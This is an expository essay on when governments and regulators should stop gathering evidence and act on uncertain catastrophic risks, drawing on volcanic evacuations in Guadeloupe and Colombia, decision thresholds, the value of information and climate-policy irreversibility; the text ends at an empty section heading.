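# When governing bodies should move from gathering evidence to acting on uncertain catastrophic risks

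## The decision and the two ways to get it wrong

When a governing body suspects that a catastrophe may happen but cannot yet tell whether it will, it has to decide when to stop studying the risk and start acting against it. This is a long-standing problem in decision theory and public policy. A governing body here means any government, regulator, international organisation or board with authority to commit resources or impose rules against a risk. If it waits for proof, the remedy may come too late, but acting on weak evidence may waste money, cause harm and lose the trust it will need for the next warning.

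Much of the theory comes from climate economics, where the question is still open. In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Hansen (2025) asks how much weight policy should give to best guesses and how much to potentially bad outcomes, and whether to act now or wait to learn more. Local officials near a volcano have to make the same choice within months or even days, so volcanoes are a convenient example.

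### What makes a catastrophic risk uncertain

The term "catastrophic risk" has no agreed definition. Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* describes the global kind by severity (a threat to lives, livelihoods or the foundations of society) and by scale (many millions of people, perhaps billions). The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2022) title covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and threats from emerging technologies. But a town threatened by a volcano faces the same kind of decision as a planet threatened by an asteroid. In a sense broad enough to cover both, a catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm that is very large for those exposed to it and hard or impossible to reverse.

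La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, shows what can make such a risk uncertain. For nineteen years its instruments had recorded about 15 earthquakes a month. In March 1976 they recorded 607, and on 8 July the volcano exploded. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, reviewed what scientists could have known at the time. Those scientists disputed the probability of a major eruption. They could not settle what was causing the activity, because their readings did not reliably distinguish rising magma from underground water and steam. They also had few past cases to go on, because the last confirmed major eruption of fresh magma dated from 1530, a century before European settlement, and traces of smaller eruptions had often vanished.

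These difficulties make each other worse. Forecasters can estimate a risk if they have either a long record, such as one of how often unrest ends badly, or a well-understood mechanism, as with an asteroid on a known orbit. When they have neither, they have to rely on the judgement of experts, who differ.

### From monitoring to full commitment

Most governing bodies have more options than further study or a full response, though public argument often presents only those two. They can monitor the threat, pay for research into it, or prepare by writing plans, mapping the danger and training staff. They can also take measures that are easy to reverse, or they can commit, which means taking an action that is hard to undo. Evidence gathering means spending time or money to learn more about a risk or its remedies before deciding.

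The prefect of Guadeloupe, the French state's representative on the island, used most of this range. He asked for a contingency plan in November 1975 and had a first draft in January. In March he formally issued the plan and requested a risk map. After the explosion in July he moved about 1,400 people out of the hospitals, emptied the prison, and asked everyone else to go back to normal life. On 15 August the authorities ordered some 70,000 people to leave.

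People could go home after the evacuation, and within four to six months they did, but not all of its effects were as easy to reverse. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) reports that the evacuation reinforced an existing plan to move the banana port from Basse-Terre, the administrative capital, to Pointe-à-Pitre, and that Basse-Terre's economy suffered long after the volcano had quietened. Whether a measure counts as a commitment therefore depends on what happens while it lasts, as well as on whether an official can end it.

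A body can also do several of these things at once. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC 2007) represents climate policy as a decision tree in which each round of choices divides money among cutting emissions, adapting to damage, building the capacity to do either, and research.

A governing body can follow a learn-then-act strategy, holding back its main response until better evidence arrives, or an act-then-learn strategy, starting the response now and correcting it as evidence comes in. Another chapter of the IPCC assessment attributes a fuller version, "act, then learn, then act again", to the economists Manne and Richels. This version is useful because it allows for further corrections, which will probably be needed.

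Learn-then-act assumes that waiting will bring knowledge. *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy* (Webster, 2000) distinguishes three ways a body can gain knowledge: letting it arrive with time, observing the system and updating its beliefs, and paying for research. A body that only waits learns only in the first way. It may even end up less sure than before, since new findings sometimes widen uncertainty, as the IPCC also notes.

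Act-then-learn relies on mistakes showing up quickly and on the body surviving them. The political economist Charles Lindblom made the classic case for it in 1959, arguing that administrators who change policy in small steps can correct their missteps fairly soon. Cox (2019), in *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks*, objects that feedback on large risks is often sparse and late, and that Lindblom hardly considers the case in which a single misstep brings ruin. This is a serious gap for catastrophes. A government can adjust a tax every year based on receipts, but volcanic eruptions are too infrequent for it to adjust an evacuation policy the same way.

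### The two errors

A governing body can err by acting on a threat that turns out to be false or by waiting on one that turns out to be real. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) calls precautionary regulation a "false positive" if it later proves unnecessary, and a warning a "false negative" if it leads to no preventive action. The 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu is a standard example of a false positive, and slow early responses to Covid-19 in 2020 are examples of waiting on a real threat.

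The authorities in Guadeloupe made the error of acting, as no magmatic eruption followed and nobody died. Komorowski and colleagues put the cost at 60 per cent of the island's annual per capita gross domestic product, excluding uninsured belongings and grazing livestock, which makes the episode one of the most expensive eruptions of the twentieth century. The episode also left many islanders distrustful of scientists.

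Nine years later, Colombia made the error of waiting. On 13 November 1985, an eruption of Nevado del Ruiz sent a mudflow over the town of Armero. The National Academies' *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991) gives the death toll as 22,000 to 24,000. Evacuation was the town's only practical protection. *Hazard*, a Florida International University case study, reproduces the volcanologist Voight's 1990 conclusion that the authorities were unwilling to accept the economic or political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm, and so delayed until the last possible minute.

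Waiting too long can do far more harm than responding to a false alarm. The losses from a false alarm are limited to the expense and side effects of the response, which a body can usually stop once it learns that the threat wasn't real. Waiting too long can lead to losses as large as the catastrophe itself, including deaths that can't be reversed. A body may therefore have good reason to act on a threat that is more likely false than true. The action threshold is the probability above which acting now leads to smaller losses, on average, than never acting. It falls as the harm from the catastrophe grows relative to the losses from responding.

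The inequality can shrink or even reverse when the remedy is itself dangerous or permanent. Officials may also weigh the two errors differently, because whoever orders an evacuation is certain to face immediate consequences, while whoever delays one faces them only if the volcano erupts. This fits Voight's account of Colombia, where the authorities gave great weight to the embarrassment of a needless evacuation.

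The European Environment Agency examined 88 alleged false alarms and found only four clear cases, according to PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk information service. Irish Environment lists the four as US swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. An opinion piece on the Cambridge Network site argues that this result follows from how the agency defined a false alarm. A case counted only if regulators had acted and the agency had high confidence that the risk was low, so contested alarms were excluded. The objection has merit, because the count doesn't measure how often precaution is needless, though it does show that critics of regulation often call an alarm false before anyone has established that it is. That rate would be hard to measure anyway, because a precaution that works prevents the harm that would have justified it. Volcanoes are unusual because moving people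 away doesn't affect the volcano, so everyone can see afterwards whether the threat was real.

### How evidence changes a probability

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much new evidence should change a belief. Imagine a region with good records of 100 episodes of volcanic unrest, 10 of which ended in a major eruption. Without other evidence, the probability that a new episode will end in a major eruption is 10 per cent. Now suppose that a particular gas appeared in 8 of the 10 episodes that led to eruptions, and in 18 of the 90 that did not. If the gas appears this time, the new episode belongs with the 26 that had it, 8 of which ended in an eruption, so the probability rises to about 31 per cent. If scientists test for the gas and do not find it, the new episode belongs with the other 74, 2 of which ended in an eruption, so the probability drops to just under 3 per cent.

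In symbols, the first result is

P(eruption, given gas) = (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The gas raises the estimated probability of an eruption because it is four times as common before eruptions (80 per cent) as in harmless unrest (20 per cent). A sign equally common in both would leave the estimate unchanged, however alarming it looked. The result also depends on the initial estimate. A geologist who began at 1 per cent and saw the same gas would end at about 4 per cent. This is one way that experts can share all their data, reason correctly and still disagree.

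The rule also shows how much a decision can depend on a faulty observation. In 1976 a mistaken report of fresh volcanic glass in an ash sample implied that new magma lay close to the surface, and it set off a public quarrel among the scientists. A laboratory's error rate limits how much its findings can change a probability, but few people ask about that rate during a crisis.

Guadeloupe had no file of 100 earlier episodes, so Hincks and colleagues built a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links hidden conditions such as rising magma to the signs they would produce, with a probability attached to each link. Experts supplied the probabilities through structured judgement. Given the observations available on 31 August 1976, the network gave a mean probability of about 0.4 for a magmatic eruption or blast and 0.5 for no eruption, so neither outcome was clearly more likely. Because tens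 of thousands of people were within reach of a possible blast, Hincks and colleagues concluded that a formal analysis like this would have supported the decision to evacuate.

### Why the outcome cannot settle the matter

If that conclusion is right, the authorities made a defensible decision and got a bad result. Decision analysts regard this possibility as elementary, but other people find it hard to keep in mind when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found this when they asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose heart surgery that carried an 8 per cent risk of death. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the students knew the odds and the physician's reasoning was the same in both versions.

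Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found a larger effect. Each participant saw only one outcome of a given decision. The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. Hindsight bias is a separate error, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. People who know how events turned out overestimate how likely that outcome looked beforehand. Members of a disaster inquiry are prone to both biases. They will tend to think the warning was clearer than it was, and then judge the decision even more harshly because people died.

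The experts who provided estimates for the Guadeloupe network also knew the outcome. If hindsight affected their estimates, it presumably lowered the probability they gave to an eruption, so it doesn't weaken the case for evacuating.

Outcomes are still some evidence of whether a decision was good. Baron and Hershey accept that where outsiders cannot find out what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision. A series of results can also be used to correct a forecaster's probabilities. For catastrophes the series is usually too short to help, so a reviewer has to reconstruct what the body knew, what it could have found out and how bad each error would have been. By that standard, the deaths at Armero do not on their own show that the Colombian authorities decided badly. Voight's account is damaging because he claims that "catastrophe was the calculated risk",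 meaning that the authorities understood the gamble and took it.

### Three questions that debates merge

"The evidence is not strong enough" can mean that the harm is unlikely, that the proposed remedy may not work, or that further study would probably change the decision. Evidence for one of these claims may give little support to the others.

In Guadeloupe, scientists argued over how likely the harm was. There was little need to argue about the remedy, because people who had left the volcano's slopes would be safe from a blast whatever was happening underground. In climate policy, the cost and effectiveness of cutting emissions are also uncertain. A government could be nearly sure of a danger and still have good reason to doubt a particular response, or it could have a cheap and reliable remedy for a danger it thinks improbable.

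Whether more study would change the decision depends on what it could find and when. In 1976, the prevailing hypothesis was that the worst explosion, if there was one, would come at or near the start of the eruption, as it had at Montagne Pelée on Martinique in 1902. If so, monitoring might not produce a decisive reading until it was too late for people to leave. Two volcanologists could agree that the probability of such an explosion was 40 per cent and still disagree about whether to wait, because only one of them expected a useful warning.

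The prospect of learning more also doesn't always favour doing less in the meantime, although many participants in the climate debate have assumed that it does. Webster compared the best first move in a two-stage decision when all uncertainty disappears before the second stage with the best first move when none does. The prospect of learning could justify either a stricter or a looser policy at the start. It made no difference unless the first move changed how much an additional step would cost or save at the second stage.

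## What more evidence is worth

A governing body can judge whether waiting for evidence is worthwhile by comparing the expected loss from acting on what it already knows with the expected loss from deciding later, when it knows more. Decision analysts have a standard method for this, which one hypothetical threat can illustrate.

### The action threshold

Suppose experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 10 per cent, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, in whatever unit the body uses to measure harm. A response causes a loss of 50 and, if it starts now, averts 80 per cent of the loss from the catastrophe. A body that never acts has an expected loss of 100 (10 per cent of 1,000). A body that acts now loses 50 for certain and has a 10 per cent chance of losing another 200, so its expected loss is 70 and acting is the better choice.

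Let p stand for the probability of the catastrophe, L for the loss, C for the cost of the response and e for the share of the loss that the response averts. Never acting costs pL on average, and acting now costs C + p(1 − e)L. The two are equal when C = peL, which gives the action threshold:

p* = C ÷ (eL)

The threshold here is 50 ÷ 800, or 6.25 per cent. The formula accounts for doubts about the remedy through e, the share of the loss that the response would avert. If that share were only 40 per cent, the threshold would double to 12.5 per cent, and a 10 per cent threat would no longer justify the response.

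Medicine has used this reasoning since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described a "therapeutic threshold" for treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their derivation, which assigns a value to each of four outcomes (treated or untreated, ill or well) and finds the probability of illness at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts two cases. A doctor may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy, because chemotherapy is so harmful.

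Even in medicine, the threshold for acting is hard to set. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best way to determine a therapeutic threshold, despite several attempts. A governing body has the harder job of weighing deaths, money and public trust against one another, and much of what looks like disagreement about evidence may be disagreement about how to weigh them.

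### The value of perfect knowledge

Now suppose the body could find out immediately, and at no cost, whether the threat was real. It would have a 90% chance of finding no threat and spending nothing, and a 10% chance of finding a real one, spending 50 on the response and still losing 200. The expected cost is a tenth of 250, or 25, compared with 70 for acting now. The difference of 45 is the expected value of perfect information, which is the most that any study of this threat can be worth to this decision.

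In a 1966 paper reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), the engineer Ronald Howard asked how much a decision-maker should pay a clairvoyant to reveal an uncertain quantity. His example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. The range of possible rival bids was only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet knowing the lowest rival bid was worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs. Knowing the rival bid let the company control whether it won the contract, whereas knowing its costs mainly helped it avoid a bad contract. A body choosing between studies should therefore ask what it could do with each answer, as well as how uncertain each question is.

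The value of information has more than one definition. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Raiffa and Schlaifer defined it in 1961 as the expected gain in utility (the decision-maker's own measure of how good an outcome is), while Howard defined it as the highest price the decision-maker should pay for the information. Both definitions give 45 in this example, where the body cares only about average losses. They can differ for a body that is especially averse to very large losses.

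At a probability of 10 per cent, perfect knowledge is worth 45. The body would act anyway, so knowledge helps only by sparing it a needless response. The response costs 50 and would be needless nine times in ten, which gives an expected saving of 45. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this figure. Below the threshold, the body would otherwise do nothing, so knowledge helps by revealing a real threat in time to respond. At a probability of 1 per cent, that is worth only 7.5 because the threat is so rarely real.

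Perfect information is worth the most at the threshold, about 47, because there the body has no reason to prefer acting to not acting. Similarly, CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that a forecast's relative value peaks for users whose ratio of protection cost to loss equals the usual frequency of the event.

### Evidence that cannot change the decision

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the threat is real. This is as reliable as the volcanic gas in the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, so the probability again rises from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent after a positive result, or falls to just under 3 per cent after a negative one. These estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold, so the body should act in the first case and hold off in the second.

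The expected cost of following the test has three parts:

- paying for the response after a positive result, which the body will see 26 per cent of the time: 0.26 × 50 = 13
- the loss that remains when the test correctly detects a threat: 0.08 × 200 = 16
- the full loss when the test misses one: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

The total is 49, so the test is worth 21, less than half the value of perfect knowledge.

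Evidence has no value for a decision it cannot change, even if it is free and shifts everyone's beliefs. In this example, a test that is right 60 per cent of the time would raise the estimate to about 14 per cent if positive and lower it to about 6.9 per cent if negative. Both are above the threshold, so the body should act either way. A test would have to be right more than 62.5 per cent of the time to affect whether the body should act, though a less accurate one might still help with a different decision, such as how large the response should be.

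Pauker and Kassirer turned this point into two further thresholds, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, a doctor should rule out the disease without testing, because even a positive result would leave it too unlikely to treat. If the probability is above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. For the 80 per cent test in this example, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 21 per cent. If the test cost 10, they would move closer together, to about 3.3 and 15.8 per cent.

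A threat with a 50 per cent probability is well above that range. The body should skip the test, even though such a threat is as uncertain as it can be in the everyday sense. A negative result would only reduce the probability to 20 per cent, which is still more than three times the action threshold.

### What delay costs

So far the knowledge has arrived instantly. If it takes time, the catastrophe may begin before the response does, or the response may work less well. Let d be the share of the loss that a late response averts. A body that waits for perfect knowledge then has an expected cost of p × (C + (1 − d)L). Setting this below the cost of acting now gives the condition for waiting:

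d > e − C(1 − p) ÷ (pL)

At a probability of 10 per cent, waiting is better only if late action still averts more than 35 per cent of the loss. A response could therefore lose more than half of its effectiveness through delay and waiting would still be worthwhile. At a probability of 50 per cent, late action must avert more than 75 per cent of the loss, so almost any loss of effectiveness makes waiting the worse choice. Delay is harder to justify when a threat is more likely, because waiting is less likely to save the body the cost of a response and more likely to hold up one it needs.

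A larger loss also leaves less room, as the last column of this table shows.

| | p = 10%, L = 1,000 | p = 50%, L = 1,000 | p = 10%, L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action threshold | 6.25% | 6.25% | 0.625% |
| Cost of never acting | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cost of acting now | 70 | 150 | 250 |
| Cost with the free, instant 80% test | 49 | 150 | 250 |
| Cost with free, instant perfect knowledge | 25 | 125 | 205 |
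| Late effectiveness needed to justify waiting for perfect knowledge | 35% | 75% | 75.5% |

When the loss is ten times larger, perfect knowledge is still worth 45, but each percentage point of lost effectiveness adds ten times as much to the expected loss. If a threat is already above the threshold, greater severity is therefore a reason to act sooner, although people often argue that it calls for more careful study first.

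These figures assume that the study gives a perfect answer. With the 80 per cent test instead, and the original loss of 1,000 and probability of 10 per cent, waiting is justified only if late action averts at least about 54 per cent of the loss. The figures also assume that a late response costs the same as an early one. If it costs more, waiting is harder to justify. If the response is hard to reverse, keeping the choice open has additional value, called option value, which favours waiting.

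The value of more evidence depends on when it arrives, because responses have a lead time, the interval between deciding on a response and that response taking effect. If a catastrophe would strike in ten years and the response takes seven to put in place, the governing body has to decide within three years. A study that reports in year four, however good, is too late to affect whether the full response is ready in time.

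Usually nobody knows when the catastrophe would strike. Suppose a response in place beforehand averts 80 per cent of the loss and one that comes later averts nothing. If the threat has a 10 per cent probability of being real, the governing body can wait for perfect knowledge as long as a real catastrophe has less than a 56 per cent chance of striking before the delayed response is ready. If the probability is 50 per cent, it can accept only about a 6 per cent chance. The disagreement in Guadeloupe over whether monitoring would give a usable warning was about how likely the catastrophe was to strike before a delayed response was ready.

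A slow catastrophe doesn't necessarily allow more time for learning. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, made this point about the climate in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Warming develops more slowly than some other potential disasters, but the climate's full response to emissions lags by centuries, so much of the warming may be unavoidable by the time scientists can tell from observations how bad it will be.

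### Deciding after each observation

Evidence often arrives in pieces, and a body can reconsider after each one. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test for this in the 1940s. After each observation, the investigator compares how well two hypotheses explain the observations so far, then either accepts one of them or takes another observation. Epstein and Ji (2019), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, credit Wald with showing that this procedure strikes the best balance between the two kinds of error. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick derived it again in 1949 by comparing the value of stopping now with the value of continuing and then choosing well.

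For the invented threat, suppose that the body can repeat the 80 per cent test as often as it likes, that the errors are independent, and that each test costs 5 but causes no delay. The body should then act once positive results outnumber negative ones by two, drop the matter once negative results lead by two, and otherwise keep testing. The total expected cost, including the tests, is about 47, compared with 54 for a single test.

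Under this rule the body acts only when the probability reaches 64 per cent, about ten times the 6.25 per cent threshold for choosing between acting now and never acting. A body can reasonably demand this much more certainty when good evidence is cheap and waiting is harmless. If each test cost 15, the body should test once and act if a positive result raised the probability to 31 per cent. If each test cost more than 21, it should act at once, while the probability is still 10 per cent. The right level of certainty therefore depends on the cost of the next test as well as on how bad the catastrophe would be.

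Delaying a response to gather more evidence adds more to expected losses when the threat is more likely. If each round of testing reduces the response's effectiveness by five percentage points, a round adds 5 to expected losses when the probability of the threat is 10 per cent, and 32 when it is 64 per cent. When these losses and the price of the test are both included, the body should act after a positive first test instead of waiting for a second.

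A firm deadline has an even stronger effect. On the last date when the response can still work, later evidence cannot help, so the required probability falls to the action threshold. A body that would have been right to demand 64 per cent earlier should now act at 10 per cent, even if it has learned nothing new. The standard has changed because the body can no longer wait, though to outsiders this may look like panic or a lowering of standards.

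The level of certainty required before acting can rise over time, as it does in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023), which models a government deciding when to make a single, permanent cut in emissions. The cost of each unit of pollution tends either to rise or to fall, and the government doesn't know which. It updates its belief by watching actual costs, which also fluctuate at random. The best policy is to cut emissions as soon as its belief in rising costs passes the required level. Larger random fluctuations delay the cut on average, because they make the trend harder to detect and waiting more valuable. A larger gap between the two possible trends brings the cut forward.

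The difference comes from the consequences of waiting. In the model by Basei and colleagues, damage accumulates but the chance to act never expires, so a government can raise its threshold for acting as its information improves. A town below a volcano can't do the same, because it may lose its chance to act while it waits. Before a governing body copies a rule from either setting, it needs to know whether its own chance to act will expire.

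### Losses without a clear upper bound

The method needs a figure for L. If the loss might be 100,000 instead of 1,000, the action threshold in the example drops from 6.25 per cent to 0.0625 per cent. If nobody can name an upper limit, the threshold approaches zero, and a body using the formula would adopt the response however unlikely the threat is. The formula then can't help the body choose among such threats, because it gives the same result for all of them.

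Weitzman's 2009 paper showed how this can happen even when the model starts from ordinary assumptions. He considered a society that values an extra unit of consumption more as it becomes poorer, and asked how much it would give up today for one guaranteed unit in the future. In simplified form the answer is

E[M] = β × E[exp(−ηY)]

where Y is the future growth of consumption on a logarithmic scale, η measures aversion to risk, β discounts the future and E means an average over all possible outcomes. A catastrophe is a very negative value of Y, which makes the exponential term enormous.

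If growth follows a bell curve whose spread the society knows, the probability of an extreme loss shrinks quickly enough to keep the average value of an extra unit finite. But the society has to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the true spread may be larger than the estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a curve with a fat tail, meaning the probability of extreme losses falls more slowly than exponentially. The value of an extra unit still grows exponentially as the loss deepens, so it rises faster than the probability falls, and the average becomes infinite.

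To keep E[M] finite, Weitzman set a floor under consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own collapse. He proved in his "dismal theorem" that E[M] grows without limit as that amount grows, however many observations the society has. More data always helps for a given floor, but no finite amount of data makes E[M] independent of the floor.

In one of his examples, a society that values its survival at 1,000 times its annual consumption per person should be willing to give up about 83 per cent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If the multiple is 100, which is roughly what Weitzman takes from studies of how people value their own lives, the same formula gives about 33 per cent. A government cannot determine which multiple to use by measuring the climate.

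The theorem also implies a limit to what further study can achieve. Observations mostly improve knowledge of common outcomes, because extreme ones rarely occur. Weitzman averaged 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and allowed for further releases of greenhouse gases from soils. He estimated a 5 per cent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 per cent chance above 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" and argued that the uncertainty was a reason to take them more seriously. Asteroids are different, because known orbits and past collisions show that a large impact is very unlikely.

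Nordhaus (2010), an economist who built some of the best-known climate models, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion. He is right about its scope, because a society that could confidently rule out very large spreads, or put a firm ceiling on the damage, would get a finite answer. Weitzman had anticipated this point in his original paper, arguing that an arbitrary ceiling only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the ceiling. He also answered Nordhaus directly in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and later wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman 2011).

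The basic ideas are the stronger part of Weitzman's case. An infinite price for one guaranteed unit of future consumption does not mean that a society should spend everything it has, as the 83 and 33 per cent figures show. The theorem also can't rank remedies that carry extreme risks of their own. Weitzman raised this problem himself and admitted that he didn't know how the tail risks of climate change compare with those of nuclear power or geoengineering. But his warning about sensitivity still holds. If a modest change in the assumed worst case reverses a recommendation, the recommendation depends on that assumption, and a governing body should know this before it cites the analysis as evidence.

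An unclear upper bound on the loss matters less when the response is cheap, safe and effective and the threat is above the threshold even on the lowest credible estimate, because larger estimates only strengthen the case for acting. The method fails when the response is also expensive or dangerous, because the result then depends on the ratio of two unknown numbers.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

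Experts may also disagree about p, or decline to give a single figure. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at the RAND Corporation, starts from the policies instead, so the body doesn't have to agree first on how likely each future is. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and try to find a policy that performs acceptably across most of the futures.

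Suppose experts in the running example put the probability of the catastrophe anywhere between 2 and 20 per cent. At 2 per cent, the expected cost is 20 for never acting, 54 for acting now and about 18 for using the free 80 per cent test first. At 20 per cent, the figures are 200, 90 and 88. Testing first has the lowest expected cost throughout the range, so the body can run the test without waiting for the experts to agree.

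If one expert extends the range to 50 per cent, no policy is best across the whole range. At that probability, acting now costs 150 and following the test costs 205. A common rule is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall against the best alternative. Acting now falls short by at most about 36, at the low end of the range, and following the test by at most 55, at the high end, so the rule favours acting now, and one expert's estimate has changed the decision. Robust methods remove the need to agree on a probability, but the body still has to decide whose estimates are credible enough to include, and a range without limits brings back Weitzman's problem.

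Epstein and Ji found that a body unsure of its probabilities may still be right to stop gathering evidence. They extended Wald's problem of when to stop sampling to a decision-maker who has a set of possible starting beliefs and judges each plan by its worst expected result across that set. If an analyst holding any one of those beliefs would stop, the decision-maker should stop too. But the decision-maker may also be right to stop when every one of those analysts would continue. Each analyst values the next observation using a single belief, whereas the decision-maker has to allow for the belief that makes continuing look worst, and that belief can change as results come in. Epstein and Ji conclude that checking the answer under each belief separately, as analysts often do, can overstate the value of further sampling.

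## How irreversibility changes the case for waiting

The case for waiting also depends on which mistakes a governing body could undo later. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry studied a government deciding whether to develop a natural area. They showed that if development is permanent and knowledge will improve, an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits understates the case for leaving the area alone. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

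### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or put off the decision until the next period. A dam built now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period and 60 in the second. If left intact, the valley will be worth either 100 or nothing in the second period, with equal probability, so it is worth 50 on average. A government that will learn nothing more about the valley's value before the second period should build now and get 70. If it waited, it would build in the second period and get only 60.

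Now suppose the government will find out what the valley is worth before the second period. If it waits, half the time it will keep a valley worth 100, and half the time it will build a dam worth 60, for an average of 80. Building now still brings 70, because the government can't undo the flooding once it learns the valley's value. Waiting is better by 10, even though the odds and the valley's average value haven't changed.

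The prospect of learning adds 20 to the value of waiting and nothing to the value of building. Arrow and Fisher called this difference quasi-option value. It is the value of information, calculated separately for each first step. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the government in the example cares only about average outcomes. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older concept of option value that did involve risk aversion, though many writers now call both "option value".

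Irreversibility is a matter of degree. If the government could remove the dam and fully restore the valley for 25, waiting would still be better, but only by 2.5. If removal cost 15, building now would be better by 2.5.

### When the remedy is also hard to undo

A dam is irreversible in two ways, because it destroys the valley and because the government can't recover the money it spent on construction. Ha-Duong (1998) points out in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* that both are reasons to wait. When the decision is whether to prevent a catastrophe, sunk investment is still a reason to wait, but harm that nobody can undo is a reason to act early. A government that replaces its coal-fired power stations to protect the climate can't get most of its money back if the danger turns out to be small. If it waits, greenhouse gases accumulate, and it can't quickly remove them if the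 danger turns out to be large.

In the earlier example of a threat with a 10 per cent probability, waiting for perfect knowledge was better as long as a late response would still avert more than 35 per cent of the loss. That assumed the body could recover none of the cost of responding. If it could recover half the cost on learning that the threat was false, a late response would have to avert more than 57.5 per cent of the loss for waiting to be better. If it could recover the whole cost, waiting would never be better, and would be as good only if the delay did no harm. A body worried about wasting money on a false alarm can therefore look for a response it can cancel or resell, instead of waiting.

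Economists who have modelled climate policy disagree about which irreversibility matters more. Charles Kolstad concluded in 1994 that sunk investment had the stronger effect, except where climate change is catastrophic. Robert Pindyck modelled a single investment to reduce emissions and found that more uncertainty about the future social cost of pollution is a reason to delay it. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), Ulph and Ulph found that for most parameter values, governments should cut emissions less now if they can expect better information later. Sunk investment can't explain that result, because their model left it out.

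These results depend partly on what counts as irreversible. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, Narain and Fisher (1998) object that Kolstad treated equipment as irreversible if it wore out slowly, when the test should be the cost of putting the resources to another use. Kolstad and the Ulphs treated greenhouse gases as irreversible only in that emissions could not be negative, which matters only if bad news would make a society want to remove more gas than it emits. Narain and Fisher also assumed that the gas hardly decays, because 13 to 18 per cent of emitted carbon dioxide may stay in the atmosphere for several thousand years. With these definitions, the accumulation of gas had a stronger effect than sunk investment.

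The type of uncertainty matters too. Pindyck modeled uncertainty about how much damage pollution does. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr looked at uncertainty about how much pollution will accumulate. They found no simple effect when this uncertainty was small, but when it was large enough, the best policy was to cut emissions immediately.

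### An estimate for climate policy

Ha-Duong estimated the net effect of the two irreversibilities. In his model, a government first chooses between cutting emissions sharply for two decades and letting them continue almost as usual. In 2020, it learns how damaging climate change will be and decides whether to hold carbon dioxide at 450 or 550 parts per million. There is a 10 per cent chance that the damage will be high, at 7.8 times the low level. Cutting emissions early makes the lower limit cheaper to reach later.

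If the government has to fix both choices at the outset, an early start is expected to cost 0.51 per cent of gross world product more than a late one. This is the opportunity cost of starting early. If the government can make the second choice after learning about the damage, the opportunity cost falls to 0.26 per cent. The difference of 0.25 per cent, or about $50 billion at the time, is the option value of an early start, and it offsets about half of the original opportunity cost.

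That is the result for the central case. Ha-Duong tried ten sets of assumptions, and the option value favoured an early start in six of them, so he concluded that the environmental irreversibility usually dominates. That majority is narrow, and it depends on which assumptions he chose to vary. When he assumed that energy systems need 20 years to change instead of 50, the option value favoured a late start, partly because a government that started late could then catch up more cheaply.

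The option value ranged from 3 to 70 per cent of the opportunity cost, and it never changed which first step was cheaper. It always reduced the advantage of the step that would have been cheaper without learning. The ability to adjust later made a wrong first step less costly, whichever step that was. But the model allowed only two first steps, and a government that can choose any level of early cuts might still adjust that level because it expects to learn.

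### Epstein's condition

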